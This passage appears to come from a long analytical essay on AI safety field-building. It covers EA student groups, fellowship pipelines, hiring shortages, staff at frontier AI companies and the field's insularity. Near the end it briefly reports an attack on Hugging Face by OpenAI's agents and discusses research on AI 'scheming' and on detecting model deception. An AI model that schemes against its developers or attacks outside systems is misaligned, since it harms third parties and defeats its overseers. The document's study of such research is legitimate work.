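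CEA's conferences give the complaint some support. At EA Global in 2023, 64% of the main-stage content about particular causes concerned existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), 21% concerned global health and development, and 15% concerned animal welfare. The leaders Rethink Priorities surveyed a year later would have divided resources more evenly, with 49% for long-term causes, 26% for animals and 25% for people alive today, excluding what they assigned to other uses. Stage time is not the same as money, but animal welfare in particular got a much smaller share of the content than the leaders would have given it of resources.

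Funding trends are harder to interpret. Robinson told AFP that global health had received much more than AI for many years. AI safety received about a third of Coefficient Giving's funding in 2025, but in 2026 it is on track to receive roughly as much as all causes combined did in 2025. Other causes do not necessarily lose money when AI's share grows, because some new donors made their fortunes in AI and might never have given to malaria charities. EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund also raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined.

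The complaint is stronger when it is about people. A gifted organiser who goes into AI safety can't also work on global health, and 80,000 Hours no longer puts as much effort into finding a replacement.

Donors who care only about AI safety also have a reason to mind this. If the people who care most about poverty and animals leave, nobody inside the movement will challenge the case for prioritizing AI safety. AI safety advocates would also lose useful advice. Robinson mentions some who consulted experienced animal-welfare campaigners about how to get AI companies to adopt safety measures voluntarily.

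### How university groups work

The two routes compete most directly at universities, where an effective altruism group and an AI safety group may recruit students in the same week. CEA supports effective altruism groups with a semester of workshops and at least three meetings with a mentor. *Organizer Support Program (OSP)* reports more than 600 organisers in 43 countries.

A typical group runs an introductory "fellowship", which is a weekly discussion course. Dave Banerjee, a former president of the group at Columbia University, describes the sequence in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023). It starts with how much good a person can do and how widely charities differ, then covers animals, threats to humanity, the importance of future generations, and AI. Near the end, participants discuss what they think, then hear about conferences, retreats and other next steps. CEA's usual version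 lasts eight weeks.

Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship paid part-time and full-time organisers and funded snacks, banners and retreats until it closed to applications at the end of 2024, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *What do Open Philanthropy's recent changes mean*. Open Philanthropy said its view of student groups had not changed. Banerjee called his own pay "outrageous" and thought it had not made him work harder. He suggested paying only students who needed the money, or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour. He expected his campus newspaper to publish an attack if it found out about the pay.

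In November 2026 the Harvard Salient, a student magazine, published *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, which accused CEA and similar groups of paying recent graduates to mix with undergraduates and convert them. The article is openly partisan, but paying organisers does make it easier to portray a student club as an outside group's recruitment campaign.

Matt Reardon and Sarah Bluhm nevertheless founded the Network for EA Support & Training (NEST) in 2026 to expand paid organising. They plan to hire full-time organisers and give university groups up to $20,000 for expenses. They found that many groups at the universities on their list had only one to three committed members, and some universities had no group. They think the hard part is finding suitable organisers.

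### Do members think for themselves?

More seriously, Banerjee charges that members adopt the leaders' view of which cause matters most and then describe it as their own conclusion. Three months after joining, he flew to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat. Almost everyone he met at the retreat told him AI safety came first. He had no time to read the counterarguments, and he went home convinced. People then rewarded him socially for this belief and asked for reasons only when he began to doubt it.

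He then did something similar to others. At the end of a course he led, he asked five participants to name the most pressing problem. Two said AI safety, two global health and one climate change. Neither of the two who chose AI safety had any background in it, but he urged them to apply for conferences and advanced programmes. He did not follow up with the other three.

That story shows how a group can come to agree about AI without anyone being persuaded, because organisers encourage the members who already agree and the rest drift away. Banerjee suspected that he overestimated how much organisers persuade people, and that those who became deeply involved mostly held similar views beforehand. He also noticed that committed animal advocates tended to stay with animal causes and that biologists tended to choose biosecurity. Good arguments for AI safety would produce agreement too, so the fact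 that most active members choose AI doesn't show whether persuasion or selection produced the agreement. It would help to know what members believed before the course and why some left.

MacAskill replied that he had felt the same pressure to hold particular beliefs. He thought local groups made it worse because new AI safety researchers are easier to count than people who have thought hard and reached their own view. But he said leading researchers are often much less certain than newcomers think. Robinson describes the same problem among the leaders. CEA defers partly to experienced people, and surveys of them can justify a focus on existential risk. That focus then affects whom CEA invites to the next meeting and survey.

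NEST's answer is to stop trying to direct members. Reardon and Bluhm want groups where people form their own views and seriously consider ideas about doing good from outside the movement, and they say they are not optimising for recruitment. In *Pluralistic EA stewardship*, NEST promises organisers money with few conditions. That promise will be hard to keep if donors want results in AI safety. NEST has already co-sponsored Alexander's student gatherings, which he justified partly by how soon advanced AI might arrive.

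A separate AI safety group avoids part of the problem because its members know from the start what the organisers believe. They may still defer to the organisers about how dangerous AI is or what to do about it, but nobody has told them they are comparing causes with an open mind. The leaders surveyed in 2024 agreed, with very little dissent, that the top 20 universities should have both kinds of group.

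The best reason for AI safety donors to prefer the effective altruism movement is that its members would be more likely than other recruits to notice when the facts change. If members chose AI because everyone around them did, they don't have that advantage.

### What happens to members later

*CEA is growing again* (2026) reports membership counts for CEA's university groups. CEA gives intensive help to a few pilot universities and lighter support to many others.

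| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory course graduates, pilot universities | 113 | 235 |
| Introductory course graduates, other supported groups | about 650 | about 700 |
| Highly engaged members, pilot universities | 36 | 84 |
| Highly engaged members, other supported groups | about 200 | about 275 |

Together, the groups had about 23% more graduates in 2025 than in 2024 and about 50% more highly engaged members. The pilot universities account for most of the extra graduates, which suggests that intensive help can revive a group. But a student can be highly engaged without having done anything for AI safety or intending to.

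CEA also estimates that about 2,700 recent users of its programmes were making significant contributions in 2025, up from 2,250. It identifies them mainly by their jobs. The total covers all causes and programmes, so it doesn't show how many of these people work on AI or how many came from a student group. Rory Fenton, who joined CEA in January 2026 to lead its evaluations, called measuring career changes a top priority but had not yet chosen a method.

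AI safety groups have little better to offer. The organisers of one at the University of British Columbia know of about seven former participants who now work in the field. Josh guesses in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that the group influenced some of them, but had expected more members to pursue such work given the level of interest.

Neither set of figures can show which kind of group adds more people to AI safety per dollar. Until better figures exist, the case for funding AI safety groups is simpler for a donor who only wants more researchers, because everyone those groups recruit counts toward that goal. Effective altruism groups make more sense for a donor who also values other causes, or who wants future grantmakers and founders to have weighed AI against them.

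## Do the people trained end up where AI safety needs them?

Training another researcher helps AI safety only if somebody can employ and supervise that person. In September 2025 about 1,100 people worked full time at AI safety organisations, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of them did technical research, and 500 did policy, advocacy and other work. These figures exclude many academics and Chinese groups, and they may be wrong for the organisations they include. One centre was listed as having 10 technical staff, but a researcher there counted 18.

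Fellowships now train more people in a year than that whole field employed. In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, which both run such programmes, expected research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year. If technical organisations grew at their long-run rate of about 21% a year, they would add only about 130 full-time jobs. The number is probably a good deal higher because donors are spending much more. Some fellows also won't look for work yet because they are students or will do a second fellowship first. But even five times as many new jobs would employ only about a third of the fellows.

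Nobody seems to publish the total number of vacancies, but some employers are hiring quickly. MATS's job advertisement *Recruiting Lead* gives a target of more than 40 full-time hires in a year, which would double the organisation's size. Kairos had ten openings when it announced its $50 million grant. The work included running workshops and supporting student groups, and none of the openings was for a researcher. Senior posts paid up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

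Employers have jobs they can't fill while newly trained people can't find work. *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* calls this an "employment marketplace failure". A likely cause is that the programmes train people for different jobs from the ones that are hard to fill.

### A pipeline built for researchers

Chris Clay made this argument in August 2025. He had finished a selective fellowship for people not yet at university, expected to move on to the next stage easily, and then spent six months applying to other fellowships without success. He concluded that the field had over-optimised its training for researchers, in four steps:

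1. More than 20 full-time fellowships existed, but Clay knew of only three for people who did not want to do research, and none of those accepted more than 2% of applicants.
2. Research fellowships accept fewer than 5%, so they select people who are exceptionally good at research and keen to make a career of it.
3. The people they accept are more likely to stay in the field, so organisations end up choosing many of their managers, advocates and policy staff from among former researchers, who are doing what they are second best at.
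4. Newcomers see this and conclude that research is the way in. Thousands apply for fellowships, while very few write to organisations offering to do something else.

Someone at the 94th percentile of research ability would just miss a fellowship, but might be at the 99th percentile as an advocate or civil servant. Clay thought the field was losing such people, and that employers made the problem worse by treating a research fellowship as proof of commitment. A manager with a business degree and years at a technology company who had joined the movement and started a local group might still look less committed than a former MATS fellow.

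A reader who had done a lot of hiring would still have chosen the former fellow. The reader had taught researchers to manage people, but did not think a business graduate could learn enough about the technology to set good priorities. Managers at technology companies often have technical degrees for the same reason. A former civil servant agreed, and described trying to teach mathematics to non-technical people at an effective altruist organisation, all of whom dropped out.

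These replies are convincing when applied to people who manage research, but much weaker for people who run conferences, talk to journalists or hire staff. The experienced recruiter also conceded part of Clay's point, acknowledging that two or three of four good hires with unusual backgrounds might not have been hired if someone else had read their applications.

Another reader explained that organisations rarely train juniors in operations, the work of keeping an organisation running, because mishandling payroll or a contract can do real damage, whereas a beginner's bad research mostly wastes a mentor's time.

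Clay had spent about 30 hours on the question, and his main evidence for which skills were scarce was the 2024 survey of 25 effective altruist leaders, which was not specifically about AI safety. Kairos and Constellation later gave better numbers:

| | Research | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowships | about 20 | about 7 |
| Fellows expected in 2026 | 2,000–2,500 | about 300 |
| People doing the work now | a few thousand | a few hundred |
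| Qualified applicants for a typical vacancy | dozens | often 0–5 |

The two pipelines are about the same size relative to the number of people already doing each kind of work, because the third row is about as lopsided as the first two. The best evidence of a shortage is therefore the last row, which comes from anecdotes and from Kairos and Constellation's own experience. The two organisations published these numbers to announce a new programme for non-researchers, so they had a reason to stress the problem.

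### Which jobs are hard to fill?

Kairos and Constellation say the hardest people to find are "generalists", who can plan and run many kinds of project. They say an accountant or lawyer can do operations work well without knowing much about AI safety, but someone who runs a fellowship or recruits staff needs to understand the field well enough to spot opportunities. Organisations therefore look for such people inside the community, and a vacancy can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom qualify, because few have that understanding.

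*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, makes a similar case about senior operations staff. Organisations want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find committed beginners or experienced people who don't share the mission. Without a good head of operations, an organisation may be unable to hire more researchers.

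The review also claims that, apart from effective altruist organisers, almost no pools of candidates outside AI safety have experience in field-building. When a reader doubted this, the review's author replied that such people exist but are hard to search for, partly because their job titles don't mention field-building. Another reader still found the claim astounding. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is more than 130 years old and has around four million members, and tens of thousands of people work as organisers in environmental, labour, religious, health and other movements. If these people are just hard to search for, a recruiter could find them by asking those movements directly.

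Employers seem to believe that researchers can learn to manage on the job, but that managers can't learn about AI safety that way. This may be true for technical research, but it is harder to believe for running workshops, since BlueDot teaches the basics of AI safety in 25 to 40 hours. Some experienced professionals report other barriers. Commenters on *New talent is coming to AI safety* complained that many jobs ask for start-up experience when people learn the same skills elsewhere, and that several people had heard they were "too rigid and rule-bound".

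The shortage of grantmakers raises the same question about standards. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for a hiring round because it had too few applications, and it routinely hires fewer people than it planned. Scott Alexander had stopped encouraging friends to apply because Julian Hazell had told him that grantmakers needed about six years' experience. Luke Muehlhauser disagreed with Hazell, pointing to four people on his team who had joined during or soon after their studies and directed large sums in grants within 18 months. A reader pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. Coefficient Giving can also take on only as many beginners as its managers can supervise.

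Critics doubt whether grantmakers with little experience of advocacy should judge policy work. A grantmaker interviewed for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argued that such experience teaches less than people expect, because advocates rarely find out which of their efforts worked. This grantmaker had started the job early in their career and so had an interest in this view. Even if the argument is right, inexperienced grantmakers will find it no easier to tell what worked, and they control far more money than advocates do.

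Some fellows can now learn grantmaking by doing it. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement in which fellows help lead grant investigations and plan new organisations, with about as much freedom as a newly hired grantmaker. This is a sensible way to train people for a job that has no obvious preparation, although it takes time from staff who already have too little.

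The evidence is weakest for founders. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence of too few founders, and suggested that plenty of people might start organisations if they had more support. Incubators want credible founders, and people usually become credible through research, so Clay's filter applies to founders too.

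Some research-related skills are scarce too. According to an analysis cited in the same review, nearly half of the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours board listed information security skills. Few programmes teach them. Policy organisations seem to want experienced political operators and people who understand both technology and government, but they publish very little about their hiring.

### The Generator Residency

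Kairos and Constellation responded to the shortage of generalists with the Generator Residency, which first ran from June to August 2026. Residents received $6,000 a month, housing, travel and a project budget, and worked from Constellation's office in Berkeley. They spent the first few weeks meeting people and developing ideas, then carried out a project alone or in a group. Some could continue for another three months.

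*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, a post about the first cohort, shows the kind of work such generalists do. Two residents organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals thinking of moving into AI safety, and two planned an eight-day course in Washington for technical people interested in policy. Another invited 40 champion debaters to Lighthaven to hear the case for AI safety. Others worked as chiefs of staff, recruiting for a new organisation or handling a senior person's emails.

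Kairos and Constellation hope to place most job-seeking residents within a year of the programme's end, so nobody can judge the programme by that standard before August 2027. They estimate that existing routes lead to only five to ten field-building hires a year. Placing even 14 of the 27 residents would more than double that.

Most of the projects, however, involved finding, training or placing other people, who also need jobs. If generalists mostly build more programmes, the field gets better at attracting applicants but not at employing them. The resident who ran workshops for new managers was working on a more immediate shortage, because an organisation with better managers can supervise more staff.

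Other programmes have followed. MATS started a track for founders and field-builders, and Gen Stream offers training to early-career generalists in London, though it may cancel a cohort if too few suitable people apply. Kairos reports that many people have begun to move from research into generalist work. If so, the shortage it described in April may already be easing for junior posts. A three-month programme can do little to ease it for senior posts.

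### Will employers still want junior researchers?

A shortage of supervisors already limits how many junior researchers the field can employ. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many organisations had money to hire but too few senior researchers to supervise more juniors, so they looked for people who needed hardly any supervision. Because every professor calls their students brilliant, as one interviewee put it, they learned little from academic references and relied heavily on recommendations from researchers they knew.

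Fellowships help employers judge candidates because a mentor watches each fellow work for months. Some employers thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close guidance. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. The disagreement shows that much of a fellowship's value to employers comes from screening.

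AI systems are reducing the need for junior staff further. Teichman's interviewees found that senior engineers got much more out of AI coding tools than juniors, because senior engineers noticed when the code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted it and produced programs that somebody had to rewrite. The organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. At the time, they wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly within an existing line of work, but most of the technical organisations expected people who could invent new lines of work to become more valuable within two years.

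MATS has not systematically checked whether employers' predictions in its similar 2024 report were accurate. The change may also come faster than Teichman's interviewees expected. In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote that many employees of frontier AI companies increasingly expected AI to do all AI research and development within a year or two. That would affect senior researchers as well as junior ones.

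Teichman described "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions and plan projects well, as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. But it is risky to train people on the assumption that choosing experiments will remain a human skill. A fellow who starts in January 2027 and takes a six-month extension will look for a job in autumn 2027, when models may be much better at choosing experiments than they are now.

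Kairos and Constellation conclude that the field gains less from each extra researcher, especially outside the top tenth, and that AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work. Both conclusions suit their programme. The second is plausible, but much generalist work could also be automated. For example, one of the Generator residents was writing software to match people with jobs. Trust, responsibility and personal contact are probably harder to automate than research or administration, and they matter most in government and in leading organisations.

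There is still a case for training junior researchers. Organisations that stop taking beginners will eventually run out of experienced people, though many funders don't think they have enough time for this to matter. AI systems might also supply some of the feedback that busy mentors can't, but this hasn't been properly tested. A fellowship could test it by giving some fellows less time with a mentor and more with an AI system, then asking employers to assess all the fellows' work without knowing who was in which group.

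### How many fellows join AI companies?

Many technical researchers want to work at the companies that build the most advanced models. These companies may have the largest team in a researcher's specialism, more computing power and better access to models. Critics of the talent pipeline therefore worry that donors are paying to train staff for companies whose products the donors fear.

The available numbers are poor. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay compiled the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships. When a reader asked in the comments how many worked for frontier AI companies, he gave an estimate from summer 2025 of 4.5%, or around 30 people, not counting those explicitly on safety teams. He had classified people quickly, and the jobs he counted could be in policy or security as well as in making models more capable.

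In an older survey, which MATS ran in 2024, three of the 72 alumni who responded said they were working on AI capabilities. Two worked on pretraining at Anthropic, the first and largest stage of building a language model, though one also worked on alignment. The third was helping start-ups that aimed to improve AI safety. So about 3% of respondents were helping to build frontier models.

Neither source gives the share of alumni on company safety teams, which is probably larger. In the 2025 count of the field, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had about 90 of the 620 technical safety staff, or 15%. If fellows are spread across employers in the same way, roughly one in seven of those doing technical safety work would be at a company. The "frontier lab" figures in *Where do MATS alumni go?*, which are between 50% and 100% for every cohort, can't be the share of alumni working for frontier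 companies, because most respondents also reported working at AI safety organisations.

If these estimates are roughly right, few fellows go straight into building more powerful models. The fellowships could still speed up AI, because two excellent engineers on a pretraining team might do more to advance it than thirty people in communications or policy. But a company that loses one applicant usually hires another, so a fellowship adds only the difference between what the two would contribute. Fellowships could make their effect easier to judge by publishing how many alumni work at each company, with safety, security, policy and capabilities jobs shown separately.

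Jobs labelled "safety" also vary. Teichman's interviewees distinguished researching new safety methods from putting those methods into products. An engineer doing product work has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Companies mostly fill these jobs from their own engineering staff, so fellows are more likely to enter through research. Nobody outside a company can do its product work, so there is a good reason to want some careful people inside. But this work also makes the product easier to sell, and Lightcone's founders had this kind of work in mind when they worried about speeding up AI.

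### Bengio's call to leave

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, a letter to people at those companies, many of whom he had trained or influenced. Bengio (2026) wrote that for years he had persuaded himself the risks were remote so that he could go on doing work he loved. He thought many company researchers might now be making the same mistake.

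He argues that safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race, partly because their work can conflict with a company's main aim of getting the next model ready to ship. He rejects the claim that a responsible company has to reach self-improving AI before its rivals or China, because he thinks none of the companies and neither country is ready to build it safely. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time. In his view, someone who stays therefore has little chance of changing the outcome and contributes their skills to the race.

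Bengio accepts that staff have "real reasons to continue", above all their access to information and resources that the public lacks. He also has an interest in whether they stay, because he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build safe AI and needs researchers. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it. That money makes his advice more practical than it would have been a few years ago, because people who leave have somewhere to go. In November he repeated his advice to CBS News, saying researchers who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing.

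Some of the best evidence for staying comes from the month before the letter. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Others had left with similar warnings, but this time important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed the warning in private chats and over dinner, and that some urged their executives to pause.

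Within days, OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff that his company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower improvement in AI models, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported it. Staff pressure may have helped, though the executives had other reasons to worry, including the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. Slowing down together is much harder than agreeing to do it. Chinese companies were close behind, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, and executives feared that an agreement between competitors might break antitrust law.

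Coxon's resignation got so much attention partly because insiders confirmed what he said. If everybody who agreed with him had already left, the companies could have dismissed his claims more easily, and nobody inside would have pressed for a pause. But Coxon, as quoted by Bengio, also said that many of his former colleagues had accepted that the race would continue and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. Such people neither object nor leave, so they provide few of the benefits of staying.

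Wiblin, who presents 80,000 Hours' podcast, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that more company staff should complain loudly, and sometimes resign and speak in public. He thinks this works because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and because executives fear that staff will decide they are working for the villains. That would make it harder to keep and recruit the people the companies need, though the threat depends on some people actually leaving.

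Wiblin also gives an example of how little influence a large safety staff may have. Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal law that would create a power to halt the training of a dangerous model but make it very hard to use. The Commerce Secretary would have to convince one particular court that the risk was imminent, and the order would lapse after 45 days. States would lose their own power to stop such a model. Anthropic's safety staff did not prevent the draft, though they might have opposed it or improved it in ways nobody outside could see.

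Joe Benton chose to leave Anthropic's safety team and was about to join METR, an independent group that tests AI companies' systems, when Coxon resigned. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, and he attributes Anthropic's better record partly to luck. At METR he can use what he learned at Anthropic, and the public can hear more of what he finds. But outside evaluators see only what companies let them see, so they need people inside the companies who will argue for their access.

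Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, thinks many staff at frontier companies could do more good by leaving to start their own projects, and has launched Project Tailwind to find and fund such founders. It bases this on the shortage of experienced people, not on a claim that their present work is wrong, so even someone who rejects Bengio's view of the companies might accept his advice. A senior safety researcher who leaves could supervise juniors at a nonprofit, where Teichman found supervision especially scarce, while a company can afford to replace almost anyone.

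Whether to stay at an AI company should depend on the job. Staying makes most sense for someone who can influence whether the company releases a model, or who studies unreleased models that outsiders can't reach. It makes much less sense for a researcher who mainly makes products more reliable and whom the company could easily replace. Shares complicate the decision, because staff who leave early may give up money they could later donate to safety work. That is a respectable motive for staying, but Bengio's account of his own career is a reason to be wary of such motives.

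### Job advertisements and company fellowships

The same disagreement applies to the 80,000 Hours job board. Critics object to the board listing jobs at frontier AI companies, because readers who trust 80,000 Hours may take a listing as a recommendation. They think the board supplies idealistic staff to organisations that are making the world more dangerous. Defenders usually reply that a company will fill a safety job whether or not the board lists it, and that it is better if someone careful gets the job.

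Removing the advertisements would remove the apparent endorsement, though anyone could still find the jobs on the company's website. The many security jobs are the hardest to classify. Better security makes it harder for criminals or hostile governments to steal a dangerous model, which most people in AI safety want, but it also protects the company's lead over its rivals.

80,000 Hours lists jobs at AI companies, while Wiblin urges people to hold those companies to account. This is consistent if the people it sends there are willing to object or resign when they should. 80,000 Hours already surveys employers about hires made through its job board. It could also ask those hired by AI companies, a year or two later, whether they had ever opposed a decision and what happened.

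Companies also train outside researchers. Anthropic runs a fellows programme, and its staff mentor at MATS. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 for external researchers, engineers and practitioners. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) reports that fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support and mentors from OpenAI's staff. They can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley, alongside people from independent organisations. Each fellow must produce substantial work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

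OpenAI selects the fellows and sets the priority subjects, which include robustness, privacy, the oversight of AI agents and the misuse of AI to cause severe harm. These subjects are useful, and fellows may have a lot of freedom within them. But the list has no obvious place for research on whether OpenAI should slow down or how well it keeps its promises. Applicants also know that OpenAI will read their proposals, so some may avoid subjects that are awkward for the company without anyone asking them to.

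Fellows receive credits to use OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. They therefore lack the main advantage that Bengio acknowledges company insiders have, yet they still depend on OpenAI for their income, supervision and perhaps their next job. A MATS fellow with a mentor from Anthropic also works on ideas that a company researcher proposed. But MATS pays the stipend, mostly from donors' money, and the fellow can look for another mentor or employer without losing that income.

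Help Net Security does not mention who owns the fellows' results, or whether OpenAI can delay or block publication. Those terms matter more than the source of the stipend. If fellows own their work and can publish it without permission, OpenAI is paying for research that might embarrass it. Otherwise, an unflattering benchmark may never appear, and outsiders will have no way of knowing it existed. Constellation could make publication rights a condition of giving company fellows a desk.

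## Does the spending build an insular field?

Critics of the field's donors think the donors' grantees have as much reason to avoid awkward subjects as OpenAI's fellows do. They also think years of spending on offices, fellowships and career advice have produced a small circle of people who fund, train, hire and agree with one another.

"Insular" covers several complaints, and each needs different evidence. Recruits may resemble one another, or the range of ideas may be shrinking. People may get in through friends. One funder's opinions may decide what everybody works on, and people in the field may not want to hear from researchers in neighbouring fields. A field could have one of these problems without the others. For example, its recruits could be mostly young men from a few universities who still disagree fiercely about what to do.

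### The First Monday study

In the main scholarly account, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and threats to humanity's survival have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four activities that sustain it: online community-building (forums and career advising), forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. Fellowships are not on the list, though much of the argument would apply to them.

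The study's conclusion about forums and career advice is that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. It opens with an imagined computer-science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and discovers the forums. The student decides to work on risks from AI, takes a job building language models and spends free time reading safety papers on the same forums. Nobody deceives the student, but the community that suggested the career also supplies most of the evidence that it was a good idea.

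In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the Overthink podcast, the lead author explained how the project began. The team started with the FTX Future Fund's grants to see who did AI safety work, and also looked at 80,000 Hours' job board. Many of the people they found had studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics or physics, and some were philosophers. Newcomers tended to read the same few books by Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Ahmed also interviewed people in the field and found most of them earnest. Not all were effective altruists, and some mainly wanted a community that would take their worries seriously.

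The study was likely to find a close-knit group because it started with the Future Fund's grants, and most of the applications that interested the fund came from insiders. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine other communities in depth. They describe how this one maintains itself but can't say whether it is more closed than others.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) nevertheless warns, based on the study, that a community that relies so heavily on trust and reputation may become a monoculture. It proposes requiring researchers to publish the materials behind their work so that strangers can check the claims.

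### Do recruits resemble one another?

In several ways they do. In early 2023 about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on threats to humanity's survival, published an anonymous critique of their own movement. They described its typical member, whom they called Sam, as a white man in his twenties or thirties, from an upper-middle-class family, who had studied philosophy, mathematics, computer science or economics at an elite university. The portrait is a caricature, but it comes from inside the movement, and the subjects Sam studied roughly match those on Ahmed's list. The critics argued that mixed groups are better at solving complicated problems, and that a uniform group can't compensate by having each member try to consider every viewpoint.

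Recruits have read similar things too. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* tabulates what 329 people named as their top influences in the funder's 2023 survey. The writings of six men (Eliezer Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Peter Singer, Bostrom, Ord and Scott Alexander) account for 101 mentions. Some respondents probably named more than one of them. The funder also chose whom to ask, and newer recruits who came through a machine-learning course may have read none of the six.

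Evidence on gender is more limited. *The Cost of a Closed Loop* (2026), by a pseudonymous product designer who works on AI and animal welfare, counts two women among the 31 technical employees listed by one AI safety organisation and two among the 12 fellows listed by another. For comparison, it cites a survey in which 71% of effective altruists were men.

If the 12 fellows were drawn at random from that population, two or fewer would be women more than a quarter of the time, so the second count is weak evidence. A random group of 31 would include two or fewer women in only about two of every thousand draws. That is hard to attribute to chance, but the employer didn't necessarily favour men, because technical staff come from machine learning, where women may be scarcer. If 15% of suitable candidates were women, a group of 31 would include two or fewer about one time in seven. The designer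 also looked at this team page after a rejection, and other organisations' pages might show a higher share of women.

The designer blames referrals, and asks how they affect a movement that is 70% male when three out of four people recommend someone of their own gender. If that rate is the same for men and women, men receive 60% of the referrals (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25), and the movement would slowly become more balanced. But if men recommend men 85% of the time and women recommend women half the time, the average is still about three in four, and men receive about 75% of the referrals. Programmes could find out which case is closer to the truth by recording who recommended whom.

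GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) offers some evidence against insularity. It describes fellows from a variety of professions and academic disciplines, some of whom took up subjects entirely new to them. This variety probably matters more to policy research than to a team of engineers. Counts of applicants and fellows by profession, country and gender would make the claim much easier to check.

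### Are the ideas narrowing?

A more serious worry than similar backgrounds is that people in the field will come to hold the same views. Critics often cite mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal parts. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in this research "misguided" and attributed the surge to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers who study language processing complain that the newcomers ignore mainstream conferences and so reinvent existing methods.

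Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two researchers in that older field, wrote that their colleagues joined in anyway because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund. They added, "There is free pizza." Money can draw researchers towards one subject without anyone ordering them to agree. By late 2025, however, Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its interpretability work, so the fashion was not permanent. That change came from a company, and doesn't show that donors or fellowships correct themselves as readily.

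Research on "scheming", where an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, has drawn a similar complaint. Transformer quotes researchers who compare it with ape-language experiments 50 years ago, when scientists who badly wanted to find language saw it in ambiguous behaviour. The researchers point out that most scheming papers come from a small, overlapping group of authors, most of whom already expected very powerful AI soon. They want stricter experiments because they take the risk seriously. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 makes it harder to dismiss fears about uncontrolled AI as groupthink, though it doesn't show that any particular experiment was sound.

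People in the field also disagree more than their shared reading suggests. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024 about how advanced AI might go wrong and what to do about it. The interviewer asked them to reason from their own views and not defer to others, and found the field more divided than an outsider might think. The sample is small, and the specialists could disagree on these questions while all assuming that AI is the problem to work on.

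The projects that beginners can join also vary. SPAR listed 137 for spring 2026. In one, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, planned to look inside a model for signs of deception. In another, Janika Schmitt of Sentinel Bio proposed studying other kinds of regulation for lessons about screening synthetic DNA orders. This variety is some evidence against a monoculture, but the mentors could still share assumptions that a sceptic would question. It would help to see which proposals SPAR rejected.

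Recruitment could narrow the field's ideas even if research doesn't. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, first drafted in December 2022, points out that organisers want people to start contributing, and so have less reason to ask whether their arguments are solid. Many organisers are not AI experts. A participant can come away believing that AI is dangerous without understanding why or having heard a strong argument against it, much like the students whose deference worried Dave Banerjee at Columbia. A course can address this with little effort by inviting a well-informed sceptic to teach a session.

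### Do people get in through friends?

The career stories that Asya Bergal collected for Coefficient Giving show that people could get in without connections, and that friends then helped them a good deal. Aric found GiveWell by searching online for the best charities, and later attended an online student conference. After that, people he knew mattered more. The leaders of Stanford's effective altruism group invited him to help with projects in Massachusetts, and he attended a workshop on AI risk by invitation. When 80,000 Hours began making videos, a colleague from an earlier teaching job brought him in, partly because they had worked well together and partly because Aric had acting experience.

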